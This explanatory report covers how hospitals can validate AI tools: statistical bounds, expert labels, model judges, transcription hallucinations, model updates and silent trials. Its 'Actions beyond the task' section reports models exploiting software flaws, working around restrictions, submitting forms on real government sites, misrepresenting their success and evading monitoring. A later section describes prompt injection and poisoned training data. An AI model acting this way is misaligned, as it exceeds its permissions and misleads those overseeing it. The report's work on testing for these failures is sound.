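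A demanding test also rejects many good models. Suppose a hospital wants to show a miss rate below 1 in 100 and requires a perfect score on 299 urgent cases. A model that misses 1 in 200, half the allowed rate, has a 22% chance of passing. A model that misses 1 in 1,000 passes 74% of the time. The hospital can reduce this problem by using a larger test that allows some misses. With 473 cases, for example, it can allow one miss and still make the same claim. It has to choose the number of cases and allowed misses beforehand, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually pass some unsafe models.

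### When the bound is wrong

The calculation assumes that each case gives new information. Suppose a team writes 30 urgent messages and rewords each one nine times, for 300 in all. If the model treats every version of a message alike, the test effectively has only 30 cases, and a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5%, instead of 1%. Messages from one patient can also overlap, since that person may describe every seizure in the same words. The epilepsy study's table of patient characteristics covers 343 people, so some of them probably sent more than one of the 503 messages.

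Running the same message several times does not add new test cases, but it can reveal faults that appear only in some runs. A model with some randomness might answer a message correctly nine times out of ten, so a single run would usually miss the fault. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes ranking the prompts that passed a shallow first test and spending further runs on those most likely to hide a failure. In the epilepsy study, the researchers removed most of this variation by fixing the settings of five models, but they could not do this for GPT-5 Mini, whose answers varied slightly between runs.

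Test scores also become too high when a team uses the test messages to improve its prompt. If a team tries 20 versions of a prompt, each with a true miss rate of 5% on urgent messages, each version has a 4.6% chance of a perfect score on a test with 60 urgent messages. If the versions made their mistakes independently, there would be a 61% chance that at least one scored perfectly by luck. Real versions would make many of the same mistakes, so the chance would be lower, but the best version's score would still be too high. Choosing the best of several models on one test has the same effect.

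A team can avoid this by keeping a final set of messages that nobody uses until the prompt and model are fixed. The supplement to *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening* shows that the prompt in the epilepsy study reused examples from the neurologists' instructions, such as "I'm out of medication". That was reasonable because it gave the models and the neurologists the same definition of urgency, but adding examples from the 503 test messages would have been a mistake.

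The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. The epilepsy messages all came from one clinic before the pandemic. Each was the first in its conversation, and the models were given only its text. A hospital would need a new test to use GPT-5 on later messages in a conversation, where "it happened again" might mean a seizure.

### Experts who disagree

Even the number of urgent messages depends on how many neurologists must agree. All five agreed that 13 messages were urgent, at least three agreed on 60, and at least one called 132 urgent. A hospital that wants to catch anything a reasonable specialist would worry about should use the set of 132 and accept more false alarms. Requiring all five to agree would test the model mainly on easy cases.

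Agreement among the neurologists also fell after their training. During practice, they reached a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.80, which the researchers cite in support of their labels. On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But if all five neurologists labelled every test message, the published counts imply a kappa of at most about 0.58 for urgency on the test. Kappa can be this low even with unanimous agreement on 76% of messages, because raters who mark most messages non-urgent will often agree by chance.

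The same counts suggest that the best models compare well with individual specialists. On each of the 47 disputed messages that were urgent by majority vote, one or two of the five neurologists had said non-urgent, so the average neurologist caught between 69% and 84% of the 60 urgent messages. GPT-5 caught 98% and GPT-4o caught 88%. The comparison slightly favours the neurologists, because each one's own vote counted towards the majority.

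The neurologists, however, raised far fewer false alarms, wrongly marking about 3% to 7% of the non-urgent messages as urgent, compared with 21% for GPT-5 and 13% for GPT-4o. The models may have been more cautious, and a neurologist told to flag anything doubtful might also have caught more urgent messages. Still, a hospital with no specialist available to read messages promptly could reasonably accept the extra false alarms.

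Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 medical studies in which people judged a language model's answers. Most of the judging panels had five or fewer members, often from a single specialty. Many used five-point rating scales or scoring rules that the researchers had written themselves, and the review lists subjective judgement among the main weaknesses. If two teams define "safe" differently, a model that one team scores 4.5 out of 5 may be less safe than a model that the other scores 4.

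Adding more test messages does not correct a mistake that all the experts share. If a panel tends to overlook a subtle warning sign, it will label those messages non-urgent, and a model that also overlooks the sign will be scored as correct. A hospital can check for this by looking at what happened to the patients afterwards. If someone went to the emergency department the day after sending a message labelled non-urgent, a doctor who has not seen the labels or the model's answer should review that message.

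### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Flight-control software engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem decades ago, when they wanted to show that a critical system would fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, that takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. With 1,000 copies running continuously, the test would last more than 340 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could avoid the need for an impractical amount of testing. Engineers had hoped to avoid it by having separate teams write several versions of a program, since all the versions would rarely fail together if their faults were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that establishing this independence at such low failure rates would take an equally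 impractical amount of testing. The same problem affects a hospital that uses one model to check another. If each model misses 1 urgent message in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same message once in a million. But showing this directly would take about 3 million urgent messages.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failing, and who began by treating all failure rates as equally likely. That observer should give the system only about an even chance of running for the same length of time again without a failure. By the same reasoning, after GPT-5's 134 successes, there is about an even chance that it would miss at least one of the next 135 urgent messages.

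People usually know more about a system than its test results, such as how it works or how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such knowledge can justify more confidence. But to be confident, after a realistic amount of testing, that a system will fail at most once in a billion hours, an engineer would need to be almost as confident before testing. That initial confidence is hard to justify for a language model, because nobody can check it line by line as they would a conventional program.

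Language models are in one way easier to test than flight software, because a hospital can run a million messages through a model without waiting for a million hours to pass. It is harder to collect realistic messages and determine the right answers. A determined deployer can collect and label enough cases to test for failure rates of 1 in 100, and often 1 in 1,000. Testing for a rate of 1 in a million would require 3 million relevant cases, which few operations could label by hand.

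*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rare behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once enough people use a model. For example, a fault that affects 1 request in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 requests, but it will occur about 100 times over a million requests.

### Model judges

Having experts read every answer is expensive, so many teams use another language model as a judge. A model judge can read 10,000 draft replies overnight and flag the dangerous ones, but it makes mistakes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges were to 12 biases, including one related to answer length. The overall rate was 35.2% for the old GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Even the stronger judges had clear biases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly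 Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most teams still either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply only rough corrections.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to use an imperfect judge without being misled by it. Experts first label a small set of answers, and the team measures how often the judge flags real failures (its true positive rate, or TPR) and good answers (its false positive rate, or FPR). If the highest acceptable failure rate is α, then a model exactly at that limit would lead the judge to flag this share of answers:

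FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The model passes only if the judge flags fewer than that by a margin large enough to cover the uncertainty, including uncertainty about the judge's error rates, which is often the largest part.

The method works best when failures are fairly common. Feng and colleagues used a limit of 25% in one illustration, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. The allowance becomes a serious problem at the much lower limits safety often requires. Suppose a hospital will accept one dangerous draft in 1,000, and its judge flags 95% of dangerous drafts and 2% of good ones. The judge would flag 2.093% of drafts from a model exactly at the limit and 2% from a perfect model. To tell these apart, the hospital has to know the judge's false positive rate very precisely. By Feng and colleagues' formula, that would take about 61,000 expert labels, even with unlimited labels from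 the judge. Without the judge, the hospital would need only 2,995 expert labels.

It would be better to use the same judge to select which drafts people read. In 10,000 drafts from the model at the limit, it would flag about 209, of which nine or ten would be dangerous. Clinicians could read all 209 and discard the false alarms. If they found no dangerous drafts, and the judge catches at least 95% of such drafts, the model's failure rate would be below about 1 in 3,000.

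The hospital would still need evidence for that 95%. It could test the judge on 59 drafts containing known dangerous mistakes. If the judge flagged every one, the upper 95% confidence bound on its miss rate would be just under 5%. Combining two such bounds brings the confidence in the overall result closer to 90%. The known mistakes have to resemble those the model makes by itself, because a judge that flags a tenfold overdose may still miss a reply that fails to ask about chest pain.

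### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer another way to combine a few expert labels with many from a model. Let f be the judge's label for a draft, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the expert's label. The judge labels N drafts that no expert has seen, and both the judge and an expert label another n. The estimated failure rate is

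average of f over the N drafts − average of (f − Y) over the n drafts

The second average corrects the first for the judge's tendency to flag too many or too few. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

Suppose a hospital wants to know what percentage of drafts are incomplete, a common and fairly minor fault. The judge flags 33% of 20,000 drafts. On another 500 drafts, which clinicians also label, the judge flags 3 percentage points more than the clinicians do. Subtracting that difference gives an estimate of 30%. If the judge and the clinicians disagree on one draft in ten, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.0 points using the clinicians' 500 labels alone. Without the judge, clinicians would have to label about 500 more drafts to get the same margin.

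The saving disappears when failures are rare. The margin depends mainly on how much f − Y varies, and a judge's false alarms can outnumber the failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 drafts labelled by clinicians would include about three dangerous ones, and the judge that flags 95% of dangerous drafts and 2% of good ones would raise about 60 false alarms. The formula then gives a margin of about 0.5 percentage points, more than four times the 0.11 the hospital would get from the clinicians' labels alone.

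A later version of the method gives the judge less weight when it is less helpful. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives this version's variance in terms of the judge's error rates. In this example, the best weight is less than 5% of full weight, and using the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by only about 4%. The reduction would be far larger with a judge that raised very few false alarms.

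The standard interval also becomes unreliable when the experts find very few failures. If 1 draft in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 500 contains none. The usual formula for the experts' labels alone would then give a failure rate of zero with no margin of error, while the rule of three would correctly give an upper limit of 0.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide intervals that do not rely on a large-sample approximation, and deployers should use one of these when failures are rare.

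### Enriched samples and synthetic cases

Hospitals can also look for urgent messages where they are most likely to be. Suppose 10,000 old messages contain 300 urgent ones. A screening model picks out 1,500 that look worrying, including 290 of the urgent ones. Doctors label all 1,500 plus a random tenth of the other 8,500, which takes 2,350 labels instead of 10,000. Each urgent message they find in the random tenth counts as ten, because they read only one in ten of those messages.

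Skipping the random tenth would leave the doctors fewer messages to review, but the test would then contain only urgent messages that the screening model had already flagged, and the model under test would probably flag most of those too. The hospital most needs to know about the ten that the screening model missed, and the doctors can expect to find only one of them in the random tenth. They might easily find none, or find three and conclude that there were 30.

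Researchers have seen both kinds of error with more sophisticated versions of this method. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* describes one that learns which problems a model tends to fail, tests more of those, and then corrects its estimate for the extra tests. It aims to measure accuracy as high as 99.999%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested several methods on computer code, using 1,024 labelled outputs for each kind of failure. Ordinary random sampling with the same number of labels usually found no failures. But where the reweighted samples covered the failures poorly, their estimates were far too low, or far too high when a single rare failure happened to turn up.

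For a safety decision, underestimating a failure rate is usually worse than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) recommends scoring estimation methods in a way that reflects the different consequences of the two errors, since a low estimate can hide a real fault and a high one can waste auditors' time.

When a team has no real examples, it can write some or ask a model to do so. The epilepsy clinic could have made up 50 urgent messages about test results, the kind its sample lacked. If a model missed any of them, the clinic would have found a weakness in an afternoon. But a perfect score would not give a miss rate for real patients, who may forget to mention the result, misspell the drug or put the urgent part in the last line. In the Dartmouth study of draft replies, small models did worse on real messages than on partly synthetic ones.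 Invented messages are therefore most useful early on, while the team can still change the prompt, and using them lets the team save its scarce real messages for the final test.

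## Errors a task test can miss, and changes after the test

Even a large test on real cases detects only the kinds of error that its scoring counts, and the result applies only to the system as tested. In the note-drafting tools that many US hospitals use, for example, one model turns a recorded consultation into a transcript, and a second turns the transcript into a draft note. The transcript or the note can be almost entirely correct and still dangerous, and either model may change after the test.

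### Invented and missing content

Language models sometimes write statements that have no basis in their input, which researchers call hallucinations. A model builds text by predicting likely next words, so it may fill a gap in the transcript with what such notes usually contain. For example, many notes about a chest infection mention a follow-up appointment, so a draft may include one that the doctor never arranged.

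Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted such errors. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from 25 mock primary care consultations, varying the prompts and procedures. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript and looked for relevant facts that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

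| Error | Sentences checked | Sentences with the error | Major errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented content | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 |
| Omitted content | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 |

More than 98% of the sentences in the notes were free of invention, but an average note had 29 sentences, so there was still about one major invention for every five notes. Omissions were more common, with about two major ones for every three notes, although a larger share of the inventions were serious. Of the 191 inventions, 56 negated something from the consultation. Automatic scores that count matching words are poor at detecting this, because "chest pain" and "no chest pain" differ by only one word.

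Notes written by people also contain errors, an average of one error and four omissions per note according to earlier research cited by Asgari and colleagues. Their best prompts compare well with that. One produced two major inventions and no major omissions in 25 notes. However, they chose it after many experiments on the same 25 consultations, so it may do worse on new ones. Even without that problem, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is consistent with major omissions in as many as 11% of notes.

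Few researchers look for these errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, of which only one analysed risks to patients and only two tested the model on data from elsewhere. The reported rates of invented content ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. These rates are hard to compare, partly because they depend on what the researchers count. Asgari and colleagues' figure of 1.47% is a share of sentences, but the same 191 inventions could have affected up to 42% of the notes.

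Fine-tuning does not necessarily stop a model from inventing details. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports invention rates of 23–25% in summaries of a procedure that removes blood clots from the brain. The models most often invented which side of the body the blocked vessel was on.

### Invented speech

A draft note can also accurately reflect a transcript that is wrong. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, in spring 2023. For 187 of them (1.4%), it added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. After one speaker said that a rescuer was coming, Whisper added a mention of a worker with "critical shock". The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, for example because they described violence or made up a health condition.

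The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

In a consultation of 1,000 words, 40 small slips give an error rate of 4.0%. If the transcript also includes the invented sentence "she stopped taking her blood thinner last week", the rate rises to only 4.8%, the same as if it had eight more harmless slips. An average over many patients can also hide a higher risk for some groups. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% of the others. The researchers suspect that long pauses are one cause.

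Koenecke and colleagues tested five other companies' services on 187 recordings they had selected because OpenAI's Whisper failed on them. The other services invented nothing comparable, so the researchers thought the problem was specific to OpenAI. But this comparison could not reveal failures that those services might have on other recordings.

Later evidence shows that the problem is wider. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading speech models from mid-2025, four of them versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia. Each model invented text in 21% to 44% of the clips, which were real speech from companies' earnings calls. The researchers chose 3,611 clips on which the models disagreed, so the rates for ordinary speech would be much lower. Some inventions occurred in transcripts with a word error rate of only about 6%. The best automatic detector they tried on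 one Whisper model found only 58.5% of the transcripts with inventions, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

### Different results from the same input

A model can give different answers when it is run twice on the same input. Engineers can reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, so that it picks the most likely next word each time. Small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and everything after that word may then differ.

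Koenecke and colleagues ran each recording through Whisper twice with the temperature at zero. When one speaker mentioned only bread and peanut butter, the first transcript added a sentence about softened butter and the second added one about egg wash. Whisper invented text for 187 recordings, and the published counts imply that it did so in both runs for 125 of them and in only one run for the other 62. A team that ran each recording once would have missed about 31 of the 187. The researchers found invented text by looking for differences between the two runs, so they would have missed any that was identical in both.

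If a fault appears in one run in ten, ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it, and a team needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Running an input 29 times is practical for the few inputs where an error would be most dangerous, such as a consultation about a change of insulin dose.

Changes to the prompt can have larger effects. Asgari and colleagues tried these three ways of producing notes from the same 25 consultations:

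| Method | Major inventions | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with a new template and style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts first, then the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

Asking the model to list the facts before writing produced six times as many major inventions, even though it sounds like a sensible precaution. Only testing could have revealed this. The improvement from four major inventions to one is much less certain. If the two prompts were equally good and the errors independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

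### Fluent answers outside the operating conditions

A general-purpose model often responds as fluently to an unsuitable input as to a suitable one, so the user gets no warning that the input is outside the tested conditions. Conventional software, by contrast, can reject a form with an empty field.

Silence is the simplest example for a speech model. Word error rate is calculated by dividing by the number of spoken words, so it is undefined when nobody speaks, and a team that measures only this rate will probably leave out silent recordings. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), earlier researchers found that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured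 86.88% on a different set and cut this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity. The rate depends on which sounds the testers choose, so a clinic should test with sounds from its own rooms, such as a printer, a crying baby or an empty room's background noise. If one recording in 200 is accidentally silent and the model invents text for 40% of those, a clinic that makes 500 recordings a week will get about one invented transcript a week.

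Models that handle many kinds of audio tasks have the same weakness. In one example in *HalluAudio* (2026), researchers asked 11 models what a speaker was saying in a recording with no intelligible speech. Six, including models from OpenAI and Google, made up a sentence, and one correctly described white noise. Some speech recognisers built on language models can also translate a passage instead of transcribing it, or drop most of what was said, according to *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026). A patient who switches between two languages may be outside the operating conditions even if the model handles each language well.

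Written inputs can be unsuitable in less obvious ways. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, a review, cites research in which models elaborated on made-up clinical details in up to 82% of cases. A doctor who misremembers a test result could therefore get a detailed discussion of a result that does not exist. The test set should include false premises, blank pages and letters about the wrong patient, and the system should pass these cases only if it points out the problem. The team should report these results separately, since a few dozen cases would barely affect an average over thousands.

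### Actions beyond the task

Many systems now give a model tools, which are functions that let it search a database, fill in a form or send a message. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant with access to a laboratory's system could look up a patient's earlier reports, order extra stains for a tissue sample and draft a message about the diagnosis. The potential harm generally grows with what the tools are permitted to do. In work with many steps, an early error can also affect everything that follows.

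Such an assistant might write a perfect summary of a patient's history but also order a stain that nobody asked for. A test that scores only the summary would count this as a success. The team would also have to examine what the model did while producing the summary.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unwanted actions. In some, a model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, sometimes one belonging to a US government agency. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, as if it were a witness. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and restricted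 some types of internet access during testing.

An accuracy test measures whether a model can do a task. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A model can score well on the first and badly on the second, and greater skill may help it get around an obstacle.

There is little evidence on how often models do such things in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which models wrote software. The model seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. These rates may not apply to hospital work, but even a much lower rate would matter if a model falsely reported that it had sent an urgent referral.

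Tests of this behaviour may not match what happens in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, which made these models look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false explanation lowered its score. Other tests could make a model look safer than it is, so a deployer should compare logs of the model's actions in testing with logs from live use.

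A useful test would record every tool use and compare it with a written list of permitted actions. It should include tasks that the model cannot finish by permitted means, for example because a record is locked. Several of the cases Anthropic described involved getting around a limit, and a test in which every tool works would never create that situation.

### Hostile inputs and tampered training data

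An error rate measured on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how often a model will fail under deliberate attack. If a fault affects one message in a million, an attacker who finds a message that triggers it can make the fault common by sending that message repeatedly.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and its material as one stream of text. For example, a referral letter might contain a line in white type telling the model to leave out the patient's allergies. Willison (2025) describes how such instructions could make a model send private data to an attacker's web address. One tool for Claude limits this risk by opening only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, but those include addresses from earlier searches, so the protection is incomplete. Some speech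 recognisers also follow instructions in the audio instead of transcribing them.

An attacker can also tamper with training data, for example by publishing web pages that teach a model to give a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears. The model would then behave normally in every test that did not contain the phrase. Suppliers train on vast amounts of public text, which deployers usually cannot inspect.

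Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that using commercial foundation models gives adversaries more ways to attack military systems and the infrastructure connected to them. Adversaries can access the same commercial models that militaries adapt. They can also recover training data or copy a model's behaviour by studying its answers, without having its weights. The researchers conclude that militaries may need to keep their AI separate from commercial models.

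Separation would not remove every weakness. Attackers can exploit models that a military trains for itself, and a small in-house team may be worse at finding flaws than a large supplier. But an adversary can practise on a public model thousands of times without alerting the military that uses it. The argument for separation is therefore strongest where opponents are skilled and patient, as in war or attacks on a power grid, and weaker for uses they threaten less, such as a farmer's crop-disease app.

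### Which changes void which evidence

A test result belongs to a particular combination of model version, settings, prompt, documents, tools and conditions of use. Changing any of these may invalidate some of the evidence, but rarely all of it. For a hospital's note-drafting tool, the main cases would be:

| Change | Evidence that the hospital must renew | Evidence that it can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
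| New model version | All measured error rates, including those for invention and unpermitted actions | The hazard list, acceptance criteria and test recordings |
| Edited prompt or settings | Error rates for every kind of note that the change could affect | The same, plus the supplier's general tests of the model |
| Replaced reference document | Results for notes that use it, and checks that the search finds the right passages | Results for notes that do not use it, if the search results are unchanged |
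| New tool or wider permissions | The hazard list and all tests of the model's actions | Error rates for the text, if a repeat of the test gives similar results |
| New clinic, language or patient group | Error rates in the new conditions | Results for the original conditions |

Retesting takes much more work for some tasks than for others. The same test can be rerun on a new message sorter overnight, because the experts' labels still apply. But a new note-writing model produces new notes, which doctors have to read. Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences, and a different model would have produced thousands of different ones. A hospital can save some of this work by listing the facts each note must contain and reusing the list to check for omissions, but it cannot list in advance every false statement a model might invent.

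### Updates and withdrawals by suppliers

Suppliers may change a model without any action by the deployer. For example, Microsoft scheduled a version of GPT-3.5 to be replaced from January 2025 for customers who had chosen automatic updates. Deployers can avoid this through version pinning, which means requesting an exact, dated version and recording it with the test results.

Updates often reduce errors. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings for which it had invented text, and it did so again for only 12. In a random sample of 250 recordings, they found one with a new invention. A hospital that had kept the old version would have missed this improvement. Older versions are not necessarily safer, but pinning a version lets the hospital test an update before adopting it.

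A pinned version also lasts only as long as the supplier runs it. The version of GPT-4 that Asgari and colleagues tested was due for retirement on Microsoft's service on 6 June 2025, 24 days after their paper appeared. GPT-5, which missed none of the 134 urgent messages in the larger Boston test, will shut down on OpenAI's standard service on 11 December 2026, along with its pinned version, which is dated about 16 months earlier. GPT-4o, used in the same hospital system's smaller test, will follow on 14 January 2027.

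OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires less, but it gave three months for GPT-4o. Even six months is short for a demanding test. A clinic that receives 300 urgent messages a year would collect about 150 in that time, half the number it would need to show that a model misses fewer than 1 in 100. The clinic should therefore keep a bank of old labelled messages rather than start collecting them when the notice arrives.

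A fine-tuned model becomes unavailable when its base model is retired. OpenAI's customers will also be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform after 6 January 2027. A hospital that depends on a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o may therefore have to switch to prompting or to another supplier, and either change would require a new validation.

Open-weight models avoid forced withdrawal because a hospital can run its copy for as long as it likes. But in the smaller Boston test, all three open-weight models missed many more urgent messages than GPT-5 did. A hospital may have to choose between a model it can keep and the model that performs best, although newer open-weight models may have narrowed that gap.

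### Regression tests and triggers

A regression test repeats checks that an earlier version passed, to find out whether a change broke anything. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before switching. The deployer should do this before the old model is shut down, because afterwards it can compare the new model only with saved answers.

The team should compare individual cases as well as totals, because two models can make the same number of errors on different cases. For example, the old and new models might each miss 10 of 500 urgent messages. If the old model missed prescription requests and the new one misses messages about test results, nurses who have learned to double-check prescription requests will be checking the wrong messages.

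As with the first test, the team should set aside some cases that nobody uses to adjust the prompt. It should also add recent cases to the bank, including every real failure it discovers. Those failures are harder than ordinary messages, so the team should leave them out of any estimate of the overall error rate.

A deployer can decide in advance which events will trigger a new validation, much as some regulators let manufacturers plan changes before making them. A hospital might use these:

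- The supplier announces a retirement or changes the version.
- Someone edits the prompt, the settings or the way the system searches documents.
- The model gains a tool or a wider permission.
- The tool reaches a new department, language or patient group.
- Clinicians start correcting drafts much more often, or much less.
- Someone reports an error that could have caused serious harm.

A fall in corrections belongs on the list because it may mean that the drafts have improved or that clinicians have stopped reading them closely. The response can vary with the event. Fixing a typo in the prompt might need only an automatic rerun, while a new model needs the full test and probably a trial on live data.

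Performance can also change when the system has not. Patients may start asking about a new drug, or a laboratory may change the layout of its reports. Such changes in the inputs are a form of drift, and they do not appear in version records. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of medical AI after development and found only 18. Few had monitored a system in live use, and the evidence came mostly from wealthy countries and disproportionately from radiology. The review also found monitoring more useful when it was linked to a way of correcting problems. A hospital that plots a weekly error rate should therefore decide beforehand who can suspend the tool and at what point.

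### Common-cause failure

Engineers add backups because two separate parts rarely fail together. In a common-cause failure, a single fault or event disables several parts at once, so the backup fails when people need it. A simple formula from reliability engineering shows how much this matters. If each of two systems fails on a share p of cases, and a share β of those failures has a common cause, then the chance that both fail on the same case is roughly

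βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each fails in 1 of 1,000 cases (p = 0.001) and the failures have no common causes, both fail together once in a million cases. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, both fail together about once in 10,000 cases, or 100 times as often.

Speech models give reason to expect such shared faults. Barański and colleagues found 13 words and phrases that all seven models invented, including "thank you" and "okay". *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained other models, such as Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so its defects can spread to them. However, two models may invent the same phrase on different recordings, so the overlap does not show how often both would fail on the same one.

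Homogenisation, the reliance of many applications on a few models, means that one fault can affect many organisations at once. Suppose each of 200 hospitals has a 1% chance per year of losing its message sorter for a day. If the faults are independent, about two hospitals lose it in an average year, almost certainly on different days. If all 200 depend on one model and share the same fault, the average is still two a year, but it comes from a 1% chance that all of them lose it on the same day. A single affected hospital could borrow nurses from its neighbours to read the messages, but this would not work if all 200 were affected.

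Withdrawing a model can have the same effect. OpenAI will shut down four of its transcription models on 26 February 2027, so every organisation that relies on them through its standard service will have to test and adopt a replacement in the same few months. If the replacement has an unfamiliar fault, many organisations could encounter it at once. A hospital group can limit the damage by moving one site to the new model a few weeks before the rest and warning other users of any fault it finds. It also needs enough staff who can still do the work without the model.

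## Trials in the workplace and checking by people

A hospital that has tested a message sorter on thousands of old messages still does not know how the sorter will handle this week's messages, or what nurses will do once they see its labels. The hospital can check the sorter's performance on current messages by running it on live data and hiding the results from the nurses, but it has to let the nurses use the sorter to learn how they respond.

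### Four kinds of study

| Study | What the hospital does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Runs the sorter on old messages that experts have labelled | How often is it right on past cases? |
| Silent trial | Runs it on new messages as they arrive, but hides the labels from staff | Does it work here, on live data? |
| Pilot | Lets a few nurses use the labels for some weeks | Can staff use it, and will they? |
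| Randomised trial | Gives the labels to some nurses, chosen by chance, and compares their patients with other nurses' patients | Are patients better or worse off? |

In a silent trial, or shadow mode, a hospital connects a system to its live data without letting the output affect anyone's care. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that a hospital can also use the trial to choose alert thresholds, deal with data security and see whether the system fits its routines.

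Live data can differ from test data in ways nobody thought to check. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, describe a model that predicted which infants had a blocked kidney. It did worse in a silent trial because the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the format of the data had changed. They add that the team could have saved time by comparing the two groups of patients before the trial.

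A pilot usually has no comparison group, so it can't reliably show whether patients benefit. The pilot at Saint-Luc in Brussels, for example, showed that doctors would use an assistant but not whether it helped their patients. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, health workers in rural Kenya used a language-model adviser for 550 newborns. Although 92% of users agreed that it was useful, independent experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and 15% partly correct, leaving about 10% that were neither.

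In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the system, so they can attribute a clear difference in outcomes to the system. Joshi and colleagues want AI developers to work backwards from such outcomes. But these trials are expensive, and few systems have been through one. A study of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three (reported in HealthDay, 2026).

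### What silent trials measure and leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, covers trials published from 2015 to 2025. Their search found 891 articles, of which 75 met their criteria. Most of the 75 reported technical scores, such as the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer reported checking the output against what clinicians found in the patients at the time, and some of those checks were much more thorough than others. The articles also contained relatively little about how staff would work with the system.

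A good technical score can be misleading if the answers used to score the model are poor. For example, a team could score a sepsis model against billing codes without anyone checking whether those patients really had sepsis. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov said that some trials used measures that were not clinically useful. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials, but Melissa McCradden leads an international project, CANAIRI, that is developing some.

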